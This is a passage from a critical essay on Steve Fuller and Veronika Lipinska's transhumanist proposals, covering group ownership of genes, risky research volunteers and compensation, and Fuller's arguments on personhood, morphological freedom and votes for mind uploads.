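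Roberts's theory gives Fuller and Lipinska some support. She argues that economists, who discuss genetic ownership in terms of costs and incentives, cannot explain why the law requires informed consent or why people fear turning themselves into commodities. She compares genetic data to land, since both are unique, tie families and communities together, and matter across generations. The comparison with land is a better argument for group ownership than the hedge fund analogy, and it doesn't depend on eugenics.

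### A family with a valuable gene

Suppose Anna belongs to a family in which 40 living people carry a rare gene variant that protects them from heart disease. She gives a blood sample at a hospital, and a company works out how the variant protects her and develops a drug that has the same effect. The drug earns £500 million in profit. If the law required the company to license the variant from its owners, and the licence fee were 1% of the profit, the company would pay them £5 million.

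| | Anna | The other 39 carriers | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No property right | Whatever the consent form promised, often nothing | Nothing | About £500 million |
| Individual property | Up to £5 million | Nothing, unless one of them sells instead of Anna | £495 million or more |
| Group property | £125,000 | £125,000 each | £495 million |

Without a property right, Anna is in Moore's position. She can sue if the doctors hid their interests from her, but her cousins can't, because nobody took anything from them.

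Individual property helps Anna less than it seems to, because each of her cousins owns a copy of the same variant and the company needs only one. If Anna asks for £5 million, a cousin with debts may settle for £10,000. The law could prevent this by giving Anna control over every use of the variant, but then she would own something in 39 other people's bodies.

Group property solves the problem of undercutting, because the company has to deal with all the carriers together, but it creates new problems. If 25 carriers vote to sell and 15 vote against, the company gets its licence and the 15 have their genetic information sold against their will. Scalambrino raises a version of this objection when he doubts that people who agreed to treat their genes as capital would also agree to put them under the control of popular opinion. If doctors find 460 unrelated carriers in other countries, admitting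 them would cut each share from £125,000 to £10,000, so the family has a reason to keep them out. And a child born with the variant would inherit the duty of stewardship along with a share, without having agreed to either.

The example is also the easiest case, because only one variant contributes to the drug. The reviewer at Utopia or Dystopia cites the writer Ramez Naam, who supports human enhancement, as saying that thousands of genes influence traits such as intelligence and personality, and that changing them may raise the risk of conditions such as schizophrenia. This is usually an objection to eugenics, but it is also a problem for hedgenetics. If 5,000 variants contributed equally to a drug and the carriers' share were again £5 million, each variant would earn £1,000. With a million carriers per variant, each carrier would get a tenth of a penny for each variant.

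Hedgenetics is therefore most plausible for rare conditions with a simple genetic cause, as David and Meredith describe it. Patients with such conditions have sometimes reached a similar result without hedgenetics. PXE International, a charity for people with a rare inherited disease of the skin, eyes and arteries, collected samples from families, negotiated with researchers over how the samples would be used, and in 2004 obtained a patent on the gene involved. The charity relied on contracts and a share in the discovery, so it didn't need a general right to own inherited genes.

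### Volunteers for risky research

The second proposal concerns people's bodies more directly. Carl Elliott writes in his *New Scientist* review, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, that proactionaries want at the very least to let willing volunteers join cutting-edge research. In a passage that Scalambrino quotes, Fuller and Lipinska complain that European policy shields citizens from risky opportunities that might leave them much better off.

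Fuller argues in the interview with the Breakthrough Institute that experiments, simulations and clinical trials provide only a map, and that nobody can learn how a new technology works without using it in the real world. He has a point about treatments that combine several technologies, because scientists usually study the effects of each one separately. But this supports monitoring patients closely after a treatment comes into use, which regulators already require for many medicines. It doesn't show that weaker protection for volunteers would produce discoveries sooner.

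The reviewer at Utopia or Dystopia makes this objection and adds that if lax rules on human experiments sped up medicine, the Soviet Union or China should have been among the world's medical leaders. The comparison proves little, since those countries also differed from the West in wealth and scientific freedom. But Fuller and Lipinska propose exposing people to more danger, so they should produce the evidence.

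In the interview, Fuller mentions both a right and a duty to take part in risky research. The difference matters because a person can decline to use a right, while a duty would conflict with the Nuremberg Code, under which the subject's voluntary consent is essential. American judges drew up the code in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. Elliott brings up the code and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe them. He complains that Fuller and Lipinska show little awareness of how their plans might sound to disabled people and ethnic minorities.

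The reviewer at Utopia or Dystopia finds it odd that Fuller and Lipinska hardly discuss protections for children, since eugenics has always aimed at reproduction. Fuller and Lipinska's appeal to willing volunteers cannot justify altering embryos, because children cannot volunteer. Unlike an adult who tries an experimental gene therapy, parents who alter an embryo impose the risk on someone else, and possibly on that person's descendants.

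### Consent and compensation

Fuller and Lipinska want the welfare state to "teach people about the risks they already take", as Scalambrino quotes them. Fuller also wants researchers to share what they learn. When Facebook altered the news feeds of some 700,000 users to study their emotions, he told the Breakthrough Institute that the fault lay mainly in how the company presented the study. He guessed that most users would have welcomed the research if Facebook had promised to give them the results in terms they could understand. He may be right, but Facebook could have asked users first, and sharing the results afterwards cannot replace consent, though it may be a fair return for taking part.

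David and Meredith object that Fuller and Lipinska would let everyone steer research by investing money or biological capital, however unequal their information. Fuller's remarks on human judgement strengthen this objection. He told the Breakthrough Institute that people's biases may cancel out, and gave the example of large engineering projects, which at least get built because their backers overestimate the benefits and underestimate the costs. But these two errors do not cancel out, because both make people more likely to go ahead. A volunteer who makes them will join a trial that a better-informed person would refuse.

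Money adds to the pressure. Suppose a trial pays £10,000 and carries a 1 in 200 chance of permanent injury. The fee is less than three weeks' pay for someone who earns £200,000 a year, but ten months' pay for someone who earns £12,000. The poor would fill the trial without being forced, and any resulting drugs or enhancements might go first to people who could afford them.

The state can reduce this problem by separating payment for taking part from compensation for injury. A high fee attracts people who need money now, but compensation goes only to the injured, so a state could keep fees modest and still compensate the injured generously. Existing law varies. The EU's 2014 regulation on clinical trials obliges member states to have a system for compensating injured participants. When a study carries more than minimal risk, American federal rules generally require researchers only to tell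 people whether any compensation is available.

Compensation is essential to Fuller's case. He told the Breakthrough Institute that proactionary people think of damages where precautionary people see irreversible loss, and that his side needs to get clearer about what would adequately compensate for the inevitable errors. He did not suggest an amount, or say whether the state or the researchers should pay it. He did take the general idea to politicians who might have to fund it, through a shortened version of Fuller (2014), *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, in a handbook for a conference that the Dutch Labour Party hosted that April.

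In the Genetic Literacy Project excerpt, Fuller and Lipinska write that their programme will need "mass surveillance and experimentation", and that many people may turn out to have been "used or sacrificed for science". They suggest that proactionaries might seek long-term benefits for the survivors. Such benefits could not compensate the dead, and benefits for survivors in general might not reach the people who were injured.

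### The comparison with soldiers

According to the reviewer at Utopia or Dystopia, Fuller and Lipinska want society to honour people who make sacrifices for research roughly as it honours soldiers. The comparison is attractive because societies already accept and admire people who risk their lives for everyone else's benefit. In the interview, Fuller said that proactionaries should promote their principle as a matter of courage, "perhaps even heroism", and stop promising convenience. This is more honest than presenting speculative treatments as a small step beyond routine medicine, as he complained some transhumanists do.

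But soldiers give up freedoms that research subjects keep. A soldier cannot leave in the middle of a battle, whereas the Nuremberg Code lets a subject end an experiment if continuing seems impossible to them, and later rules let participants withdraw at any time. States also conscript soldiers, so anyone who takes the comparison seriously and believes in a duty to science has to explain why there should be no draft for medical trials.

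Honour can also become a poor substitute for help. In his 2016 reply to Lynch, Fuller wrote, in a passage on Protestant theology, that the proper end of compassion is for sufferers to understand rationally that their plight serves a higher purpose. An injured volunteer might find some comfort in that, but would still need medical care and an income. Armies pay pensions to wounded soldiers and to the families of the dead, and a state that asked its citizens to take similar risks for science would owe them at least as much.

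## Personhood, gender and changing bodies from 2015 onward

Fuller and Lipinska turned to gender in their last known joint piece, "Is Transhumanism Gendered? The Road from Haraway", a ten-page chapter in Collier's *The Future of Social Epistemology*. The same book has a chapter by Fuller alone on justice in a "proactionary age". The partnership seems to have ended with the joint chapter. The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective's *Site Bibliography*, which covers that journal's posts up to 2024, lists dozens of pieces by Fuller but no later one with Lipinska and none by her alone. Fuller was the sole author of the articles on legal personhood from these years.

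### Haraway's cyborg and the transgender alliance

In "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), Donna Haraway used the cyborg, which is part organism and part machine, to argue against feminists who looked for solidarity in an essence or experience common to all women. According to a summary from Middlebury College, some of those feminists had claimed a privileged view of the world for women as the more "natural" gender. Haraway wanted to cross such boundaries, including those between humans and everything else. *Sapience + Care* quotes her as imagining people "not afraid of their joint kinship with animals and machines". Her view is in tension with Fuller and Lipinska's definition of transhumanism, under which people should extend whatever sets humans apart.

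Fuller cites the chapter for one point in *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism* (2016), which he wrote alone. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that we are free to do whatever we want if we leave others the same freedom, and transhumanists add that we are free to be whoever we want. Fuller thinks this makes transhumanists "natural allies" of transgender activists, and he gives the example of Martine Rothblatt, a transgender lawyer who advocates mind uploading. The citation doesn't show how he and Lipinska answered the question in the chapter's title.

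The alliance between transhumanists and transgender people has a real basis, since both groups deny that birth settles what a body should be. But many transgender people describe transition as living openly as the person they already were. Fuller writes that morphological freedom, the claimed right to change one's form, has more to do with who you want to be now than with "being yourself (over time)". If he is right, the two groups want rather different things.

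Feminist critics have challenged transhumanism's treatment of gender. *I Don't Want to Be Flesh*, an essay on the television drama *Years and Years*, points to the shortage of women among transhumanism's leading figures. It also treats Fuller and Lipinska's term for the movement, "ultra-Enlightenment", as a sign that transhumanists put a white, male idea of reason first. *Imagining Technotranscendence* (2025), a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, disputes the idea that transhumanists imagine a future without gender. Rothblatt is a prominent exception to the shortage of women, but her example alone doesn't refute the thesis.

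### Earning the status of human

Fuller returned to law in *Political and Legal Prolegomena to an Extended Republic of Humanity, or Transhumanity* (2015), a year before the morphological freedom article. He separates civil rights from human rights. Citizens of a republic grant each other civil rights as equals, and for most of history people had to earn these rights by showing competence, usually in managing property. The United Nations declared in 1948 that everyone born *Homo sapiens* has human rights. Fuller finds this a curious hybrid, because it bases on heredity what people once had to achieve.

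Fuller instead proposes "human citizenship", which he compares to an open-door immigration policy for other kinds of being. An ape or an android could become "human" by meeting standards set by the existing members. He models this on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge questions a hidden respondent and accepts it as intelligent if its answers are good enough. A "Welfare State 2.0", for which he cites the last chapter of the joint book, would help candidates reach the standard through training, gene therapy or prosthetics, much as compulsory schooling did for human children. Lawyers would also devise a "Privacy 2.0", under which the judges could see what a candidate had done but not what it was made of. Fuller notes that the Latin *persona* meant an actor's mask.

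Fuller says that tests of ability opened politics to people without inherited wealth. Sometimes they did, but officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until 1965. The members of a community who set a test also mark it, and they can fail anyone they dislike. Fuller sees part of this danger. He discusses the sociologist W.E.B. Du Bois, a Black man with a Harvard doctorate who met suspicion because he matched white standards. The mask is meant to stop that kind of cheating.

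Carrigan (2025), in *Posthumanism provides an (inadvertent) intellectual foundation for the legal claim of LLM personhood*, warns that firms could use the legal subjectivity of manufacturing robots to shield themselves from legal challenge. Carrigan is criticising the posthumanist Rosi Braidotti, whose outlook Fuller rejects, but the warning applies at least as well to Fuller's scheme. If an android crushed a worker's hand, the company that built it could tell the worker to sue the android, which owns nothing and so could not pay damages.

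Fuller suggests that membership of *Homo sapiens* may be neither necessary nor sufficient for being human, which would leave the status of newborn babies and people with advanced dementia in doubt. He also describes a better rule, from the Catholic philosopher Daryl Wennemann, under which belonging to the species is sufficient but not necessary. Androids could then count as human, and babies still would, but the rule would give up the principle that everyone must earn that status.

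### Chimpanzees as citizens

In December 2013 the lawyer Steven Wise asked New York courts to recognise a right to bodily liberty for four captive chimpanzees and to let them move to a sanctuary. Fuller thinks Wise is seeking protection for the chimpanzees and calling it a right. He draws on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who divided rights into four elements, and says Wise relies on only one, immunity from what others might do, which would give the chimpanzees no powers or duties.

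A New York appeal court rejected one of the claims in 2014 on similar grounds, holding that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. In 2018 Judge Eugene Fahey of the state's highest court replied that infants can't bear them either, yet nobody doubts that a court may free an unlawfully detained infant. His reply is also a problem for Fuller, who favours the "will theory", which treats rights as means of self-assertion and includes a "right to be wrong". The "interest theory" explains more easily why a baby has rights, since a baby has interests long before it can assert anything.

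Fuller would rather "uplift" animals, enhancing them until they can deal with humans as equals. A friend and colleague of his calls this "cross-species imperialism" in *How Far Could Animal Rights Go Anyway?* (2016), because it assumes there is only one proper way to be intelligent. Fuller had partly conceded the point, writing that one prominent argument for uplift was not far from the classic defence of empire. He also compares admission to the human circle with joining the European Union, where candidates meet conditions and gain rights in stages, although states apply to join the EU and animals do not apply for citizenship.

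The article names Lipinska only in a passage on human volunteers. Some ethicists doubt that results from animal studies reveal much about humans. Fuller says that he and Lipinska concluded in their book that review boards should relax their limits on human participation, so that willing people could join risky studies that would otherwise endanger animals needlessly. This argument for risky research is more humane than most in the book, though it depends on the volunteers giving sound consent.

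### Locke's person and the right to a new body

On 14 December 2015 Zoltan Istvan, the Transhumanist Party's candidate for US president, took a "Transhumanist Bill of Rights", which had no legal force, to the Capitol in Washington. Its six articles cover humans, "sentient artificial intelligences", cyborgs and other advanced beings. Article 3 grants morphological freedom, the right to do whatever one wants with one's body or intelligence "so long as it doesn't hurt anyone else". Article 4, surprisingly for a transhumanist document, calls for "every reasonable precaution" against existential risks such as plagues and rogue artificial intelligence. The bill does not specify who pays when a change of body goes wrong.

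Fuller opens his 2016 article with the bill and then turns to John Locke's idea of the person, which transhumanists claim to extend. For Locke, "person" was a forensic term, used to decide who answers for an act. Fuller credits him with attaching personhood to individuals. Before Locke, in Fuller's account, families, churches and states were persons, and individuals had that status only as members of them. A noble who committed murder might negotiate a settlement, while officials might imprison serfs as a group until one confessed.

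English courts had used habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging a detention, for centuries before Locke published his chapter on personal identity in 1694, and Parliament had strengthened it in 1679. Fuller's claim that habeas corpus presupposes Locke's idea therefore oversimplifies the history. Locke can still be the best philosopher of individual responsibility even though the concept did not start with him.

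Fuller also thinks that Locke's social contract depends on rough natural equality. People have different talents, but everyone has strengths and weaknesses, and everyone dies, so we need each other about equally. Morphological freedom would undermine this equality. Someone with replaceable organs and a stored copy of her mind would have much less to fear from a neighbour who had neither, and less reason to accept common rules.

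This argument suits Thomas Hobbes better than Locke. Hobbes based equality on the fact that even the weakest can kill the strongest. Locke understood equality as an equal right to freedom, which he said differences in age, virtue and ability did not affect. On his view, the enhanced neighbour gains no authority over the unenhanced one. Fuller's worry remains serious in practice, because the unenhanced neighbour might keep all her rights but lose the bargaining power to defend them.

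Other transhumanists have found Locke more helpful. Hughes (2006) traces the struggle to base citizenship on personhood instead of humanity back to him, and argues that great apes meet many of the criteria for some rights, while a brain-dead human may not be a person. Hughes is concerned with who qualifies for citizenship, whereas Fuller asks whether citizens could still live under one contract once their bodies differed radically.

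### Why Fuller looks to the welfare state

Fuller argues that morphological freedom fits the welfare state better than the libertarianism transhumanists often voice. A welfare state, like an insurer, deals with a population whose members share statistical properties. It sets a pension age, for example, by how long people tend to live. The healthy pay for hospitals because they may become sick. If people could also change their bodies at will, they would have a reason to care how society treats bodies they might one day have.

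But insurers pool risks that people do not choose. A taxpayer who willingly pays for a stranger's cancer treatment may object to paying for a third set of experimental limbs. Fuller needs a rule for which changes the public should support, but he raises the question of a just distribution without answering it.

Fuller explains why Istvan and other politically minded transhumanists favour a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He sees it as a capital base from which people could try out new forms without being stuck with the failures, "a bit like how bankruptcy law or debt forgiveness works". He calls the idea "rather anti-libertarian", but that judgement is hasty, since the libertarian writer Charles Murray has proposed replacing the welfare state with a basic income.

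The comparison with bankruptcy fails for physical injuries, because a court cannot repair a damaged nerve the way it can cancel a debt. Suppose the basic income is £12,000 a year, and a woman needs a £60,000 operation to remove a failed implant. The operation would cost five years' income and leave her nothing to live on in the meantime. She would need medical care and compensation as well as the basic income, and Fuller and Lipinska did not provide these for injured research volunteers either.

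### How much should 10,000 uploads count?

Fuller then imagines a society in which some humans live in enhanced biological bodies and others run as programs on computers. He calls the first group downloads and the second streams, after the music industry's terms. The British charts at the time counted 100 streams of a song as one download. Fuller is "tempted" to apply the same ratio to politics, so that uploaded people would have to band together to be heard.

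Under this rule, 10,000 uploads would count as much as 100 people with bodies. The table puts them in a town with 5,000 voters with bodies and compares three other rules. One is based on Fuller's guess that a thousand simulated humans on one computer might cost about as much to run as one living human. The last assumes that the uploads are 20 copies each of 500 people.

| Rule | Uploads' votes | Share of all votes |
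|---|---|---|
| One vote for each upload | 10,000 | 66.7% |
| 100 uploads count as one person | 100 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 uploads count as one person | 10 | 0.2% |
| One vote for each original person | 500 | 9.1% |

The only basis for the ratio of 100 is the music charts. Chart compilers discount a stream because playing a song once is a smaller commitment than buying it. The discount reflects what listeners do, and a streamed song is just as much a song as a purchased one. Fuller instead applies the discount to the person who exists as a stream. The compilers also treat the number as a commercial convention, and they raised it to 150 in January 2017. A similar change to Fuller's ratio would have cut the uploads from 100 votes to 67.

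Giving every upload a full vote is worrying because a rich candidate could copy himself 10,000 times. The 100-to-1 rule only makes this more expensive, because a million copies would still get 10,000 votes. Giving each original person one vote, shared with any copies, would stop it, but two copies who have lived apart for thirty years may disagree about everything and still have to share a vote.

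The discount also contradicts Fuller's article from the year before. In that article he called the preference for carbon over silicon the last prejudice to overcome and wanted judges to ignore what a candidate was made of, yet the discount takes away 99% of an upload's vote because it runs on a computer. Fuller admits that his solution covers only "a very simple and extreme transhumanist polity". He also thinks uploads who share memories might merge into a collective mind, in which case nobody would know how many voters there were.

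### Who answers for an earlier self?

Fuller observes that transhumanists care more about extending human capacities than about explaining when an individual remains "the same" after enhancement. He proposes no rule of liability, although Locke intended his forensic concept of the person to provide one.

Suppose Clara steals £90,000, has her mind uploaded as three copies, and dies. Locke held that a person extends as far back as their consciousness reaches. All three copies remember the theft, so each seems to be Clara, although they are plainly three different people. In company law, debts can pass to the successors of a firm that splits up. A court could apply the same rule here and make the copies repay the £90,000 between them. A prison sentence is harder to divide. If Clara would have served three years, sentencing each copy to three years would triple the punishment, while sentencing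 each to one year would assume that punishment can be divided like a debt.

Suppose Clara erased the memory before the upload. On Locke's theory the copies would be innocent, and anyone with the right equipment could escape punishment for any crime. Courts today do not accept amnesia as a defence, and they would have good reason not to start. The simplest rule would be that people may change their form but keep their obligations. Even Fuller's bankruptcy analogy supports this rule, because bankrupts generally still have to pay criminal fines.

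The law already treats someone as the same person after an ordinary change of body, so a person who changes legal gender or receives a prosthetic arm keeps the same debts and contracts. The difficult cases all involve copying, merging or erasing minds. Morphological freedom is therefore much easier to defend for bodies than for "intelligence", although the Transhumanist Bill of Rights covers both.

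The condition that nobody else gets hurt is less clear than it looks, even for bodies. If ten of a warehouse's fifty workers get implants that let them lift twice as much, their employer may raise everyone's targets, forcing the other forty to have surgery or lose their jobs even though nobody has injured them. Osborne and Rose, in *Against Posthumanism*, argue that technologies for augmenting bodies leave us fundamentally persons, embedded in surroundings that support us. A right defined for each body separately will not account for harms of this kind.

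### Personhood since 2020

Fuller's wish to extend personhood has become more common, and so have objections to it. Siraganian (2026), in *Two Problems with Personhood*, notes that the word was rare until the 1990s and has caused confusion as it moved into law and politics. *Tool or Colleague?*, which argues against legal personhood for AI, finds that supporters of AI personhood argue much as others have for corporations, fetuses, animals and trees, presenting each extension as the next step in a history of progress. Fuller's 2015 article argues in the same way, treating race, class, gender and species as barriers to overcome before silicon.

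Claimants to legal personhood need different things. A corporation needs to own property and be able to be sued, a river needs a guardian who can go to court, and a chimpanzee needs to be released from captivity. A legislature can grant any one of these without the others. Fuller's "human citizenship" combines moral standing, legal capacity and political membership in a single status, so a being that qualifies for one must qualify for all.

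Fuller has since loosened the boundary of that status. As a fellow at Aachen in 2021–22, he suggested in *Who are 'You' in the Future of Humanity?* that "human" should again be treated as a vague term, linked to whether a being can learn and how it conducts itself. This proposal continues his interest in education as a way of becoming human, but a registrar would find it hard to apply.

*How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, Fuller's review of Stefan Sorgner's 2022 book on cyborgs, calls morphological freedom the "core normative principle of transhumanism". Fuller criticises Sorgner as "cishuman", his word for the view that only those born *Homo sapiens* can be human, and for dismissing the idea that people might live on in digital form. He also thinks Sorgner neglects people who want to leave humanity, such as Neil Harbisson, an artist with an antenna in his skull that turns light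 into sound, who campaigns for "cyborg rights" distinct from human rights. In 2015 Fuller had written about beings who might want to be recognised as human. Harbisson is the opposite case, and a court that recognised him as a cyborg would have to decide whether he still had the human rights he was born with. It would be reckless to let anyone lose those rights by changing category, even by choice.
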